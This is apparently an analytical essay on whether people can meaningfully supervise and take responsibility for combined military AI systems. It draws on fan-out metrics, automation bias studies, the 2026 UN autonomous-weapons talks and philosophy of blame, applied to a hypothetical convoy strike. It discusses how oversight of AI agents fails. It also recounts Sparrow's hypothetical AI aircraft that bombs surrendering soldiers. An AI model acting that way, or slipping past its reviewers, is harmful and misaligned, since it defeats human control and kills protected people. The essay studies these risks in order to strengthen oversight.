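Fan-out is an estimate of how many systems one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, developed it for robots. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer to speak of interaction effort, because most of the work is mental and hard to time.) The formula is:

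fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each robot can run unattended for 120 seconds and needs 20 seconds of attention, fan-out is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7. While one robot runs alone for two minutes, its supervisor has time to attend to six others.

This calculation assumes that the supervisor notices at once when a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. If late noticing adds 20 seconds to each interaction, one person can supervise 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4 robots, three fewer than before, although the robots themselves are no worse. This figure is still an upper limit, not a prediction of how many someone will manage well.

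Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, nine of them serving or trainee officers. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, with one of four levels of automation. Problems that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. Including waiting time reduced the estimated capacity by between 36 and 67 per cent. The reduction was smallest at the highest level of automation, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

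Assistance backfired when the computer highlighted periods in which the operator would soon be overloaded and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and large queues of problems built up. Only three people were tested at each level of assistance, so this is weak evidence about this design, but it shows that a tool meant to reduce workload can draw attention away from the battle.

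The formula fits combined AI systems less well than it fits drones because it assumes that the supervised systems are alike and work independently. Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assume independent tasks and note that mixed teams raise further issues. In a combined system, a classifier's mistakes go straight to the planner while the officer is busy elsewhere. She also has to understand the connections between the systems, and the number of connections grows faster than the number of systems. Four systems can form six pairs, and seven can form 21.

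Neglect time is also hard to measure for an AI agent. An operator can see on a map that a drone is circling uselessly, but may not notice that a language model has gone wrong, because it can keep producing fluent text. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a related problem with robots. When they measured neglect time by watching people, the result depended partly on trust, because users who distrusted a robot intervened sooner. A contractor could therefore report a high fan-out for a product just because the people in the trials trusted it too much.

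### One person and a hundred robots

Field trials have far exceeded the numbers in these calculations. Adams, Hamell and Walker, in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), studied the final field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. At a US Army urban training site, one team's swarm commander directed both drones and ground robots. The researchers estimated the commander's workload with an algorithm that combined five kinds of load. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

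This is compatible with a fan-out of four or seven if the commander directs groups instead of individual robots. An order to surround a building takes about as long to give to thirty robots as to three if software assigns each robot its place. Commanders of large human units work similarly.

The trial is good evidence that one person can direct many machines through a mission. It is weaker evidence about situational awareness, because it mainly measured workload and the commander's tasks were unlike reviewing a targeting summary. A single integrator team had also assembled the swarm. The officer in the convoy case had only four programs, but several organisations controlled them, and nobody had told her how the programs depended on one another.

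### Taking over when automation fails

Automation tends to help people most when it works and leave them worse prepared when it fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation. The degree rises as a machine does more of a job, and as it moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The analysis covered routine performance, performance after automation failed, workload and situational awareness.

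More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situational awareness and made people worse at coping with a failure. These harms were most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and chose what to do. Maven users who ask a program to organise drone footage therefore face less of this risk than commanders who receive ready-made options from Agent Network would. Johnson (2025) mentions intermediate levels of automation as one way to reduce the trade-off. For example, a planning system could set out the evidence about a column and leave the officer to propose the response.

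Automation bias makes failures harder to notice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and whether the AI was described as highly tested.

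Short training courses may therefore be risky, because a little knowledge could lead wary beginners to trust a system before they know enough to doubt it. The evidence is indirect, since Horowitz and Kahn did not teach people about AI and then measure the change. Other differences between the groups could explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Still, the effect of calling an AI highly tested is relevant to the Pentagon, which promises rigorous testing for Agent Network.

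### Displays that show reasoning and uncertainty

One response is to show officers how a system reached its recommendation and how uncertain it is. Mercado and colleagues tested such displays in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle while a computer assistant offered a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants made better decisions as the display added the assistant's reasoning and then its uncertainty. They took no longer, and their workload did not rise.

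Findings in the wider literature are less consistent. Richard and colleagues conclude in their review that such displays tend to improve awareness and performance, but that some increase mental effort or help with one task and not another. Explanations can increase over-reliance if they make a recommendation seem more plausible without helping people check it.

The uncertainty display in the convoy case showed the officer 98 per cent. A larger or clearer version of that number would only have made her more confident in a mistake. She needed to see that it came from two reports whose errors the software had treated as unrelated. A commander who sees this can question whether the errors are unrelated, since shared errors are a known problem among AI models. A display can show this only if each developer passes on how its program arrived at a figure and the orchestration layer keeps that information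 when it merges the reports.

### Reading an approval rate

If officers approve 98 per cent of a system's recommendations, the recommendations may be good, or nobody may really be reviewing them. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rises both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. If officers approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.

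The approval rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are flawed, a careful officer rejects those 20 and approves the other 98 per cent. A careless officer who rejects 20 at random also approves 98 per cent, but on average stops fewer than one of the flawed ones. Even a rate of 100 per cent could come from an officer who approves everything without checking, or from a careful one in a week when every recommendation is sound.

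Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. These records would expose the random rejections in this example, but not the flawed recommendations that officers approved. The organisers of an exercise can measure how often officers catch flawed recommendations by planting some that they know to be wrong and counting how many the officers stop. They would need to plant a fair number, because an officer who stops 18 out of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere between about 68 and 99 per cent.

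They would also need to repeat the exercise and not rely on it to keep people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the extra care that followed a visible failure seemed to disappear after a single correct task. An officer who did well the day after an exercise might do worse a month later.

US Army Cyber Command bases its supervision of AI agents on their record. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that the command treats each agent like a new human operator. People check its work and retrain it, and the command gradually loosens the limits on what it may do (DefenseScoop, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). He said no agent had strayed so far. This is a cautious way to introduce agents, and the agents work on computer networks, not missile strikes. But a clean record justifies looser limits only if the people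 checking would have noticed a fault, and Eubank gave no figures on how many faults they catch.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Nearly all these findings come from settings unlike a wartime headquarters. The participants are often students or programmers who work alone for an hour or two on problems with a known answer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that studies of how people supervise AI in their actual work are only beginning.

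A headquarters has some advantages over the volunteers. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* notes that targeting may involve hundreds of people working over months. A legal adviser or an intelligence analyst may catch what a tired officer misses, and people who know that a mistake could kill civilians presumably check more carefully than volunteers do. These advantages shrink when software compresses the process, as it did before the Minab strike. Nobody from the teams that assess civilian risk had reviewed that strike.

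War also creates difficulties that experiments leave out. Schraagen warns of a gap between demonstrations under ideal conditions and actual use, and doubts that AI tested in peacetime will be robust enough in war. Staff may be short of sleep, and the enemy will try to deceive them. Errors may also be rarer than in experiments, which makes them harder to catch, because an officer who sees one flawed recommendation in a thousand has far less reason to look for it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, four of the six tasks contained an error. Participants saw their results halfway through, so they knew that work could pass the checks and still be wrong, but they still missed nearly half of the silent errors in the second half.

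Some specialists doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critic in the debate over levels of automation, argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They prefer to study real work and draw design principles from it. If they are right, pooling 18 experiments, as Onnasch and colleagues did, does not remove the doubt, because the experiments may all share the same simplifications.

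Planners would therefore be unwise to staff a headquarters by putting laboratory figures into the fan-out formula. The direction of the findings is more dependable than their size. People missed plausible errors and lost track of unattended systems in different tasks, with software nearly twenty years apart. Trained crews had similar lapses in the attacks on the Black Hawks and the Iranian airliner.

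A military could get better figures by running such trials with its own staff and the combined system they use. Boardman and McNeish recommend reassessing human control whenever separate systems become part of a larger one. They also accept that there may be too many systems, or their information may be too complex, for any person to supervise in real time. People may then have to exercise control beforehand, by deciding where, when and for what purpose the systems may operate.

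## Can humans still control the combined system in a meaningful way?

Commanders who limit where, when and against what a weapon operates can have real control over it, even if nobody watches it work. A combined system is harder to control this way because each state can limit its own program without anyone setting limits for the whole system. Philosophers, campaigners and diplomats have argued since 2013 about what makes human control meaningful, mostly with a single weapon in mind.

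### Tracking and tracing

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Richard Moyes, a member of the group, urged the British government to define such control over "individual attacks" (Wood, 2026). The phrase spread quickly, although the group gave little detail about what it required. Campaigners wanted more than the limited control of someone who presses a button without understanding the machine or the situation.

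In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These reasons include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. The second, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Both conditions build on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who argued that people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons.

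One way to check tracking is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the result changes. In the convoy case, that fact is who was in the trucks. If the trucks had carried soldiers, the officer would have read the same line of text with the same 98 per cent, so the combined system did not track the reason that mattered most. It did track others, since the classifier would have reported family cars differently and the missile would not have launched without the officer's approval.

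State B's analyst might have changed the outcome by looking at the column and suspecting that it was made up of refugees. When the coalition bypassed the analyst, tracking failed even though nobody had altered State B's tool. The tool still suited State B's purposes, but the coalition needed flags reliable enough to support an attack.

Tracing failed because no one person had both the understanding and the responsibility:

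| Who | What they understood | What they had accepted responsibility for |
|---|---|---|
| The officer of State A | Her orders and the summary on her screen | The strike |
| The integrator's engineers | How the software arrived at 98 per cent | Delivering complete summaries on time |
| State B's staff | Why its flags needed an analyst's check | Flags used in their own headquarters |
| State C's engineers | That the planner expected confirmed targets | Pairing targets with weapons |

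The theory allows "one or more" people to hold the moral understanding, so one could argue that these people together satisfied the tracing condition. But they had never combined their knowledge, and none of them knew that they needed to. If they had met before the operation, the officer might have learned enough to satisfy the condition herself.

Wood thinks the tracking requirement is too strict. In his example, he sets his office thermostat and forgets that a visiting colleague has an illness that makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's illness, but Wood still controls it, and the failure is his. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it recklessly. Wood argues that weapons don't respond to moral reasons and that international law does not require them to.

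This is a good objection for guns and thermostats but a weaker one for software that describes targets. Someone firing a rifle has to judge who is a soldier. The coalition's software did part of that judging for the officer and showed her only the result. If armed forces give a system part of the job of telling civilians from soldiers, it is reasonable to require that its output depend on which of them are present.

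### Control through planning and design

Merel Ekelhof, in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), looks for human control throughout the military targeting process, not only at the moment of firing. Planners choose a target, intelligence staff and lawyers check it, and others match a weapon to it. A pilot may release a bomb on coordinates without seeing what is there. The organisation may therefore have a great deal of control over the choice of target even when the pilot has little.

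Steven Umbrello (2021) combines this account with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. Engineers constrain what a system can do long before anyone plans a mission, so he looks for control in design as well as in military planning.

This is realistic about how armed forces work, and it doesn't treat the last person in the chain as the only one who matters. But it depends on the stages fitting together. Inside State B they did, because every flag went to an analyst who could reject it. The coalition took a product from the middle of State B's process and put it into the middle of a different one, though each state could still truthfully say it controlled its own planning.

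The same problem arises in design. State C's engineers sensibly built their planner for lists of confirmed targets, but that design became dangerous when someone outside their organisation sent the planner unconfirmed targets.

Control that is spread across planning and design can therefore survive in a coalition if somebody has authority over the handovers between states and can refuse a connection. That person would have to hear about every relevant change of procedure. This would be difficult, since State B's staff may not think that how they use one analyst concerns anyone else.

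### Limits set beforehand

Wood defends the use of weapons that nobody can redirect or override after launch, arguing that people can control them through the decisions they make beforehand. Some limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a large building. Users can also choose an area and a period in which the weapon is likely to meet only military targets, and set the characteristics it must detect before it attacks. Wood borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people write the rules, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

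He also argues against the original demand for control over individual attacks. If that meant human involvement in every engagement, he says, it would be a ban in disguise, because it would rule out anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades and that have to react too quickly for a person to take part.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out on their vehicles.

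The night-time rule would have been unreliable for judging the convoy, because the bombardment had driven families onto a farm track after dark. Wood would presumably answer that competent users revise their limits as conditions change. That is a fair answer for one weapon with one set of users, but a coalition also has to tell everyone whose program relied on the old assumption about the revision.

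Limits set by different states can also add up in ways that none of them intended. Suppose three programs work in sequence, each limited to inputs less than 30 minutes old. State A's classifier uses footage, State B's tool uses the classifier's reports, and State C's planner uses the tool's flags. Because the clock restarts with each new output, the planner could propose a strike based on footage nearly 90 minutes old. At 30 kilometres an hour, the trucks could by then be almost 45 kilometres away. The coalition could fix this with a single limit measured from the time of filming, but only if every program passes that time on.

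A limit can also stay in force while the task it was meant for changes. State C's planner still operated in the same area at the same hours, but once it received unconfirmed flags, it was helping to decide which vehicles the coalition would attack.

Wood's argument assumes that the weapon does not learn during use, an assumption he calls crucial. Even if none of its programs learns, a combined system can change during use in ways that defeat the purpose of this assumption. When Stanley's teams connected new intelligence sources to Maven during the Iran war, rules officers had written for the earlier combination might have had different effects in the new one.

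Some limits set in advance still work despite these problems. If three states each mark out an area where a missile may land, and all three rules apply at launch, the missile can land only where the areas overlap, regardless of which program proposed the target or what was in the summary. This requires that the rules apply to the missile itself and that there is no way to launch it that bypasses them. A rule such as "attack only military vehicles" offers much less protection, because a person or program first has to decide which vehicles are military. In the convoy case, the coalition left that decision to the software.

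### Directives agreed in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" as a more formal way of deciding beforehand. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander would record what autonomous systems are authorised to do when the systems are too fast, too slow or too numerous for people to follow.

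Commanders would prepare by working with the systems in simulation, where they could slow down a cyber defence enough to follow each decision or speed up an uneventful undersea patrol. Experts would advise them on likely outcomes. If something went wrong, a legal review could compare what happened with what the commander had authorised.

Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that medical care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not discuss. She tells militaries to take this evidence seriously, but she also thinks machines may be easier to bind than people, since an autonomous system cannot change its mind about the agreement.

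A developer can change part of the combined system after a commander has authorised its use. If the system contains six programs and each is updated every 60 days, on different dates, the combination changes every ten days on average. After each change, the version the commander authorised no longer exists. The coalition could freeze all updates during an operation, but it would then have to leave any faults it discovered unfixed until the freeze ended.

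Devitt's standard of consent is also hard for a coalition to meet. A care directive is less valid if the patient signed it on misleading or insufficient information. Devitt argues that commanders likewise are not truly autonomous in agreeing to future actions unless they have the relevant facts. Suppose the officer of State A had signed a directive for the coalition's software without hearing about State B's analyst. On Devitt's account, the signature alone would not have made the officer morally responsible. Devitt also concedes that a contract may not fully explain an AI's emergent behaviour.

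Preparing a directive might be more useful than the directive itself. If the three states had rehearsed with the whole combined system, including the orchestration layer, they might have discovered that nobody was checking the flags, but only if someone had suggested a scenario with refugees in army trucks. Writing separate directives for each state's own program would not prompt such a rehearsal, so the idea works for a coalition only if the states write a directive together.

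### What the UN expert group agreed

Diplomats have had much the same argument under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts under the convention spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, and adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. The text is non-binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

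The group changed its wording on control more than once. Wood explains that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" had earlier replaced "meaningful human control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the group's chair asked whether people could exercise such control indirectly, before a system selects its target. In the final week, the phrase became "control and human judgment".

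The order of the words mattered to several delegations. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel said that the old order could lead people to expect continuous human control over a system's operation, when people might instead exercise judgement through its design, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls needed to keep an attack lawful, and warned against focusing too narrowly on one point in a system's life. Greece accepted the change because the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control. Singapore opposed a proposal that users should be able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, because air defences may have only seconds to respond.

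The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Controlling the effects means anticipating, directing and limiting them. This standard suits combined systems fairly well, because a strike has one set of effects however many programs contributed to it. The convoy officer could direct the missile to a place and perhaps limit the damage around it, but she could not anticipate whom it would kill because she did not know how the software had identified the column.

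Predictability did worse in the negotiations. Wood quotes a 2025 draft that called for effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep such requirements, and Mexico welcomed them as a foundation for human control and accountability, according to a United Nations transcript.

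The final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The organisation says Russia, the United States and certain other states weakened the text by insisting on changes.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described the outcome more favourably. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, he said that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement may partly substitute for predictability. It less obviously substitutes for traceability, which an inquiry into a combined system would need to find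 out which program's output led to a strike.

In den Bosch also listed measures on responsibility and accountability. According to a United Nations transcript, while the group was still discussing the draft, Peru welcomed its recognition that accountability cannot pass to machines and that systems should operate within a responsible human chain of command. The convoy strike involved three chains of command. Each state could meet that requirement by keeping its own program within its own chain, and there could still be nobody responsible for the combined system.

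Several states also limited what they were agreeing to. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. It also opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties took up the report at a Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument and to recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, the Turkish outlet Anews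 reported. The parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to the conference president's account in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The Straits Times reported that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement in the September text. At the preparatory meeting, Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own forms of control. Coalition members could then choose incompatible forms.

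Supporters of a treaty outnumbered its opponents but lacked the consensus that the convention requires. About 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues. The November mandate goes somewhat further by requiring the experts to develop an instrument, but any party can still block a binding one.

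The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, Anews reported. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its August paper proposed allowing autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. The rule would exclude targets such as a civilian bus that carries troops for a day, because the bus may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. The convoy would still have been a difficult case, since its trucks looked like army vehicles but belonged to a haulage firm.

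### Do the texts cover combined systems and decision support?

The UN drafts could be read to cover weapons made up of separate parts. Article 36 (2025) warned that the phrase "an integrated combination" might suggest that every function had to be in one physical unit, although they may be dispersed. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) used "functionally integrated combination", which could more easily include a classifier in one place and a missile in another. This draft wording does not specify who controls the combination when its parts belong to different states.

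Before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded how the group understood its final characterisation, according to a United Nations transcript. Whether a system falls under it depends on what the system is capable of doing, not on its designers' purpose or its primary function. He also explained the expression "specific group of targets", which helps to separate autonomous weapons from others. It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. Specifying only a category and leaving the system to find the objects within it does not take the system outside the characterisation.

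On this reading, the convoy strike is probably not covered. The officer approved one particular column, and the missile flew to it. But the software had found the column, described it and proposed the attack, so one can doubt whether she really "determined" the target. In den Bosch's explanation leaves open how much of that work a person has to do.

The emphasis on capability might bring some combined systems back under the definition. Suppose the link between State C's planner and its missile battery could trigger a launch without approval, but the coalition chose to require a human click first. The combined system would then arguably be capable of selecting and engaging targets alone, even if an officer approved every strike. An integrator could change whether the system meets the definition by adding or removing one software permission, without any state buying a new weapon.

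Neither in den Bosch's summary of the report nor the account by Human Rights Watch mentions decision-support systems. A program that only makes recommendations does not engage targets, so a text about weapons that select and engage targets would seem to cover it at most as a component of such a weapon. Maven and Agent Network, as the Pentagon describes them, would then fall outside the text unless somebody connected them to weapons that could fire without further human approval.

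American policy sets a similar boundary. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wood notes that its requirements include making systems readily understandable to trained operators and giving them transparent feedback on system status. That wording may have changed, since the president's 90-day deadline for an update passed on 3 September.

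The requirement that operators understand the system is the most relevant to the convoy, because the officer did not know what the 98 per cent meant. But the directive's definitions concern weapon systems. If State C were the United States, the directive would apply to its missile. It is much less clear that the directive would apply to State B's movement tool or a private company's orchestration layer, where the misunderstanding began.

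## Who is morally responsible when no one foresaw the outcome?

Even if no directive or treaty covers the software that misled the convoy officer, somebody may still be to blame for the deaths. Philosophers describe two ways a harm can leave nobody to blame. A machine may behave in a way that no one could predict, or so many people may contribute that none of them did enough to be held responsible. The convoy strike involved both. The people most responsible are probably those who connected the programs without testing the connection, but they also have plausible excuses.

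### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The manufacturer states in it what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

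A machine that learns during use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for everything they do, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. He also thinks society will not give them up, because simpler machines cannot do the same work.

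A similar gap opened in the convoy case, and it did not depend on the programs learning. Each program worked as specified, so Matthias's rule for ordinary machines would make the operator responsible. But the officer had at best a manual for each program and none for the combination, so she lacked the control that a manual is supposed to give.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses this problem to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. His first premise is that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when nobody can be held responsible treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Rules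 such as distinction also have no force unless somebody is bound by them.

Sparrow then argues that none of the three obvious candidates is responsible. The programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it makes choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then do not determine what it does. A stray artillery shell is different, because a commander accepts the risk of it by firing. The machine cannot be responsible because people would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the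 blame.

He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but understand too little to be responsible for what they do.

The argument depends on the weapon choosing in some strong sense, and Sparrow admits he cannot say exactly what this involves. A reader who doubts that present AI systems choose anything will treat them like artillery and hold the commander responsible. The argument also depends on how often the responsibility gap appears, because Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault and objects only to weapons that typically leave no one responsible.

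The difficulty remains even when a human gives approval. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marking aircraft as friend or foe. If the software shows the wrong icon, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the attack that follows. The convoy officer was in much the same position.

### The problem of many hands

The older problem comes from government and does not involve machines. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of ascribing moral responsibility to any one official when many contribute to a decision in many ways. The usual responses assign responsibility by position in the hierarchy or to the group as a whole, and he thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether that person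 has a good excuse.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains why some common excuses fail. Officials often say that if they had not done something, someone else would have. If that excused one of them, it would excuse all the others, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. To be responsible, the head of an oil company need not have foreseen which safety procedure a particular drilling team would skip. It is enough that the executive should have known that pressure to finish quickly makes such lapses likely.

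In a combined system, unpredictability and the large number of contributors make each other worse as obstacles to assigning responsibility. Sparrow's aircraft is unpredictable, but investigators would have fairly few people to question about it. Many people contribute to a ministry's decisions, but an investigator who collects all their papers can often see why events turned out as they did. In the convoy case, the relevant facts were scattered among several organisations, so nobody was well placed to foresee the strike. Because nobody foresaw it, few of the contributions looked wrong at the time. The classifier's engineers can say that they did only a small part of the work. If someone replies that small parts add up, the engineers can say that they did not know what theirs would be combined with.

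*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024) describes how an error can cascade through such a chain. A faulty detection leads planners to misjudge a target's military value, which leads others to attack it. The paper argues that if the people who made the earlier decisions could not have detected the error, neither could the person at the end. This does not always follow, since the last person may know something the earlier ones did not. For example, the convoy officer may have heard that families were leaving the town.

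### Separating causing from being to blame

Chockler and Halpern, two computer scientists, offer a way to state some of these distinctions precisely. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a contributor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 ÷ (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the contribution decisive. Someone who did not help to cause the outcome has degree 0.

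Suppose that three classifiers vote on whether a vehicle is hostile, and the majority wins. If they split 2 to 1, changing either majority vote would change the result, so k is 0 and each of those two classifiers has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all three vote "hostile", one vote must change before either of the others becomes decisive, so k is 1 and each classifier has a degree of 1/2.

| Votes for and against "hostile" | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of each vote for "hostile" |
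|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3–0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |

An integrator could therefore reduce every developer's degree of responsibility by adding classifiers that agree, even if no developer took more care. The degrees for the two votes in the first row add up to 2, and those for the three votes in the second add up to 1.5, so the degrees are not shares of a fixed total.

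The four programs in the convoy case worked in a chain instead of voting. The strike required every step: the classifier's report of army-pattern trucks, the movement tool's flag on the column, the merged summary, the planner's proposal and the officer's approval. Each step therefore has degree of responsibility 1, and adding more contributors to a chain does not reduce anyone's causal responsibility. Because every step has the same degree, this measure cannot show who was most at fault.

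Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, separate from responsibility, which depends on what people believed before they acted. They take each situation a person thought possible, multiply its probability by the person's degree of responsibility in it, and add up the results. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the loaded one, every marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10.

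The convoy officer's approval would cause civilian deaths only if the trucks carried civilians, so her degree of blame equals the probability that they did, which her screen showed as 0.02. But suppose that on nights of heavy bombardment, 60 of every 100 columns fitting both reports are civilian. If she had known that, her degree of blame would have been 0.6, thirty times as high.

The formula does not determine which figure to use. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 if it is based on what the doctor believed. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the degree of blame high. Judging people only by their actual beliefs would reward them for not asking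 questions, but if we used everything that anyone in the coalition knew, we would blame the officer for facts she could not have learned in four minutes.

The measure can also understate the blame of the people who build a system, because one of their design decisions can affect thousands of strikes. Suppose the integrator's engineers believed that their way of merging reports would cause one wrongful strike in every 1,000. Their degree of blame for any particular strike is 0.001, but over 10,000 strikes they should have expected ten wrongful ones. An officer who approves a few strikes a night would expect far fewer wrongful strikes at the same error rate.

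Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter morally. They point out that President Truman was certainly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly requires considering what else he could have done. A high degree of blame in their sense is therefore a reason to examine someone's conduct closely, but it does not show that the person acted wrongly.

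### Was using an untested combination already wrong?

One reply to the gap arguments is that somebody acted wrongly before the strike by using a combination of systems that nobody had tested. Matthias partly allows for this. He says the lift's manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter and doubts that a safer design was always available.

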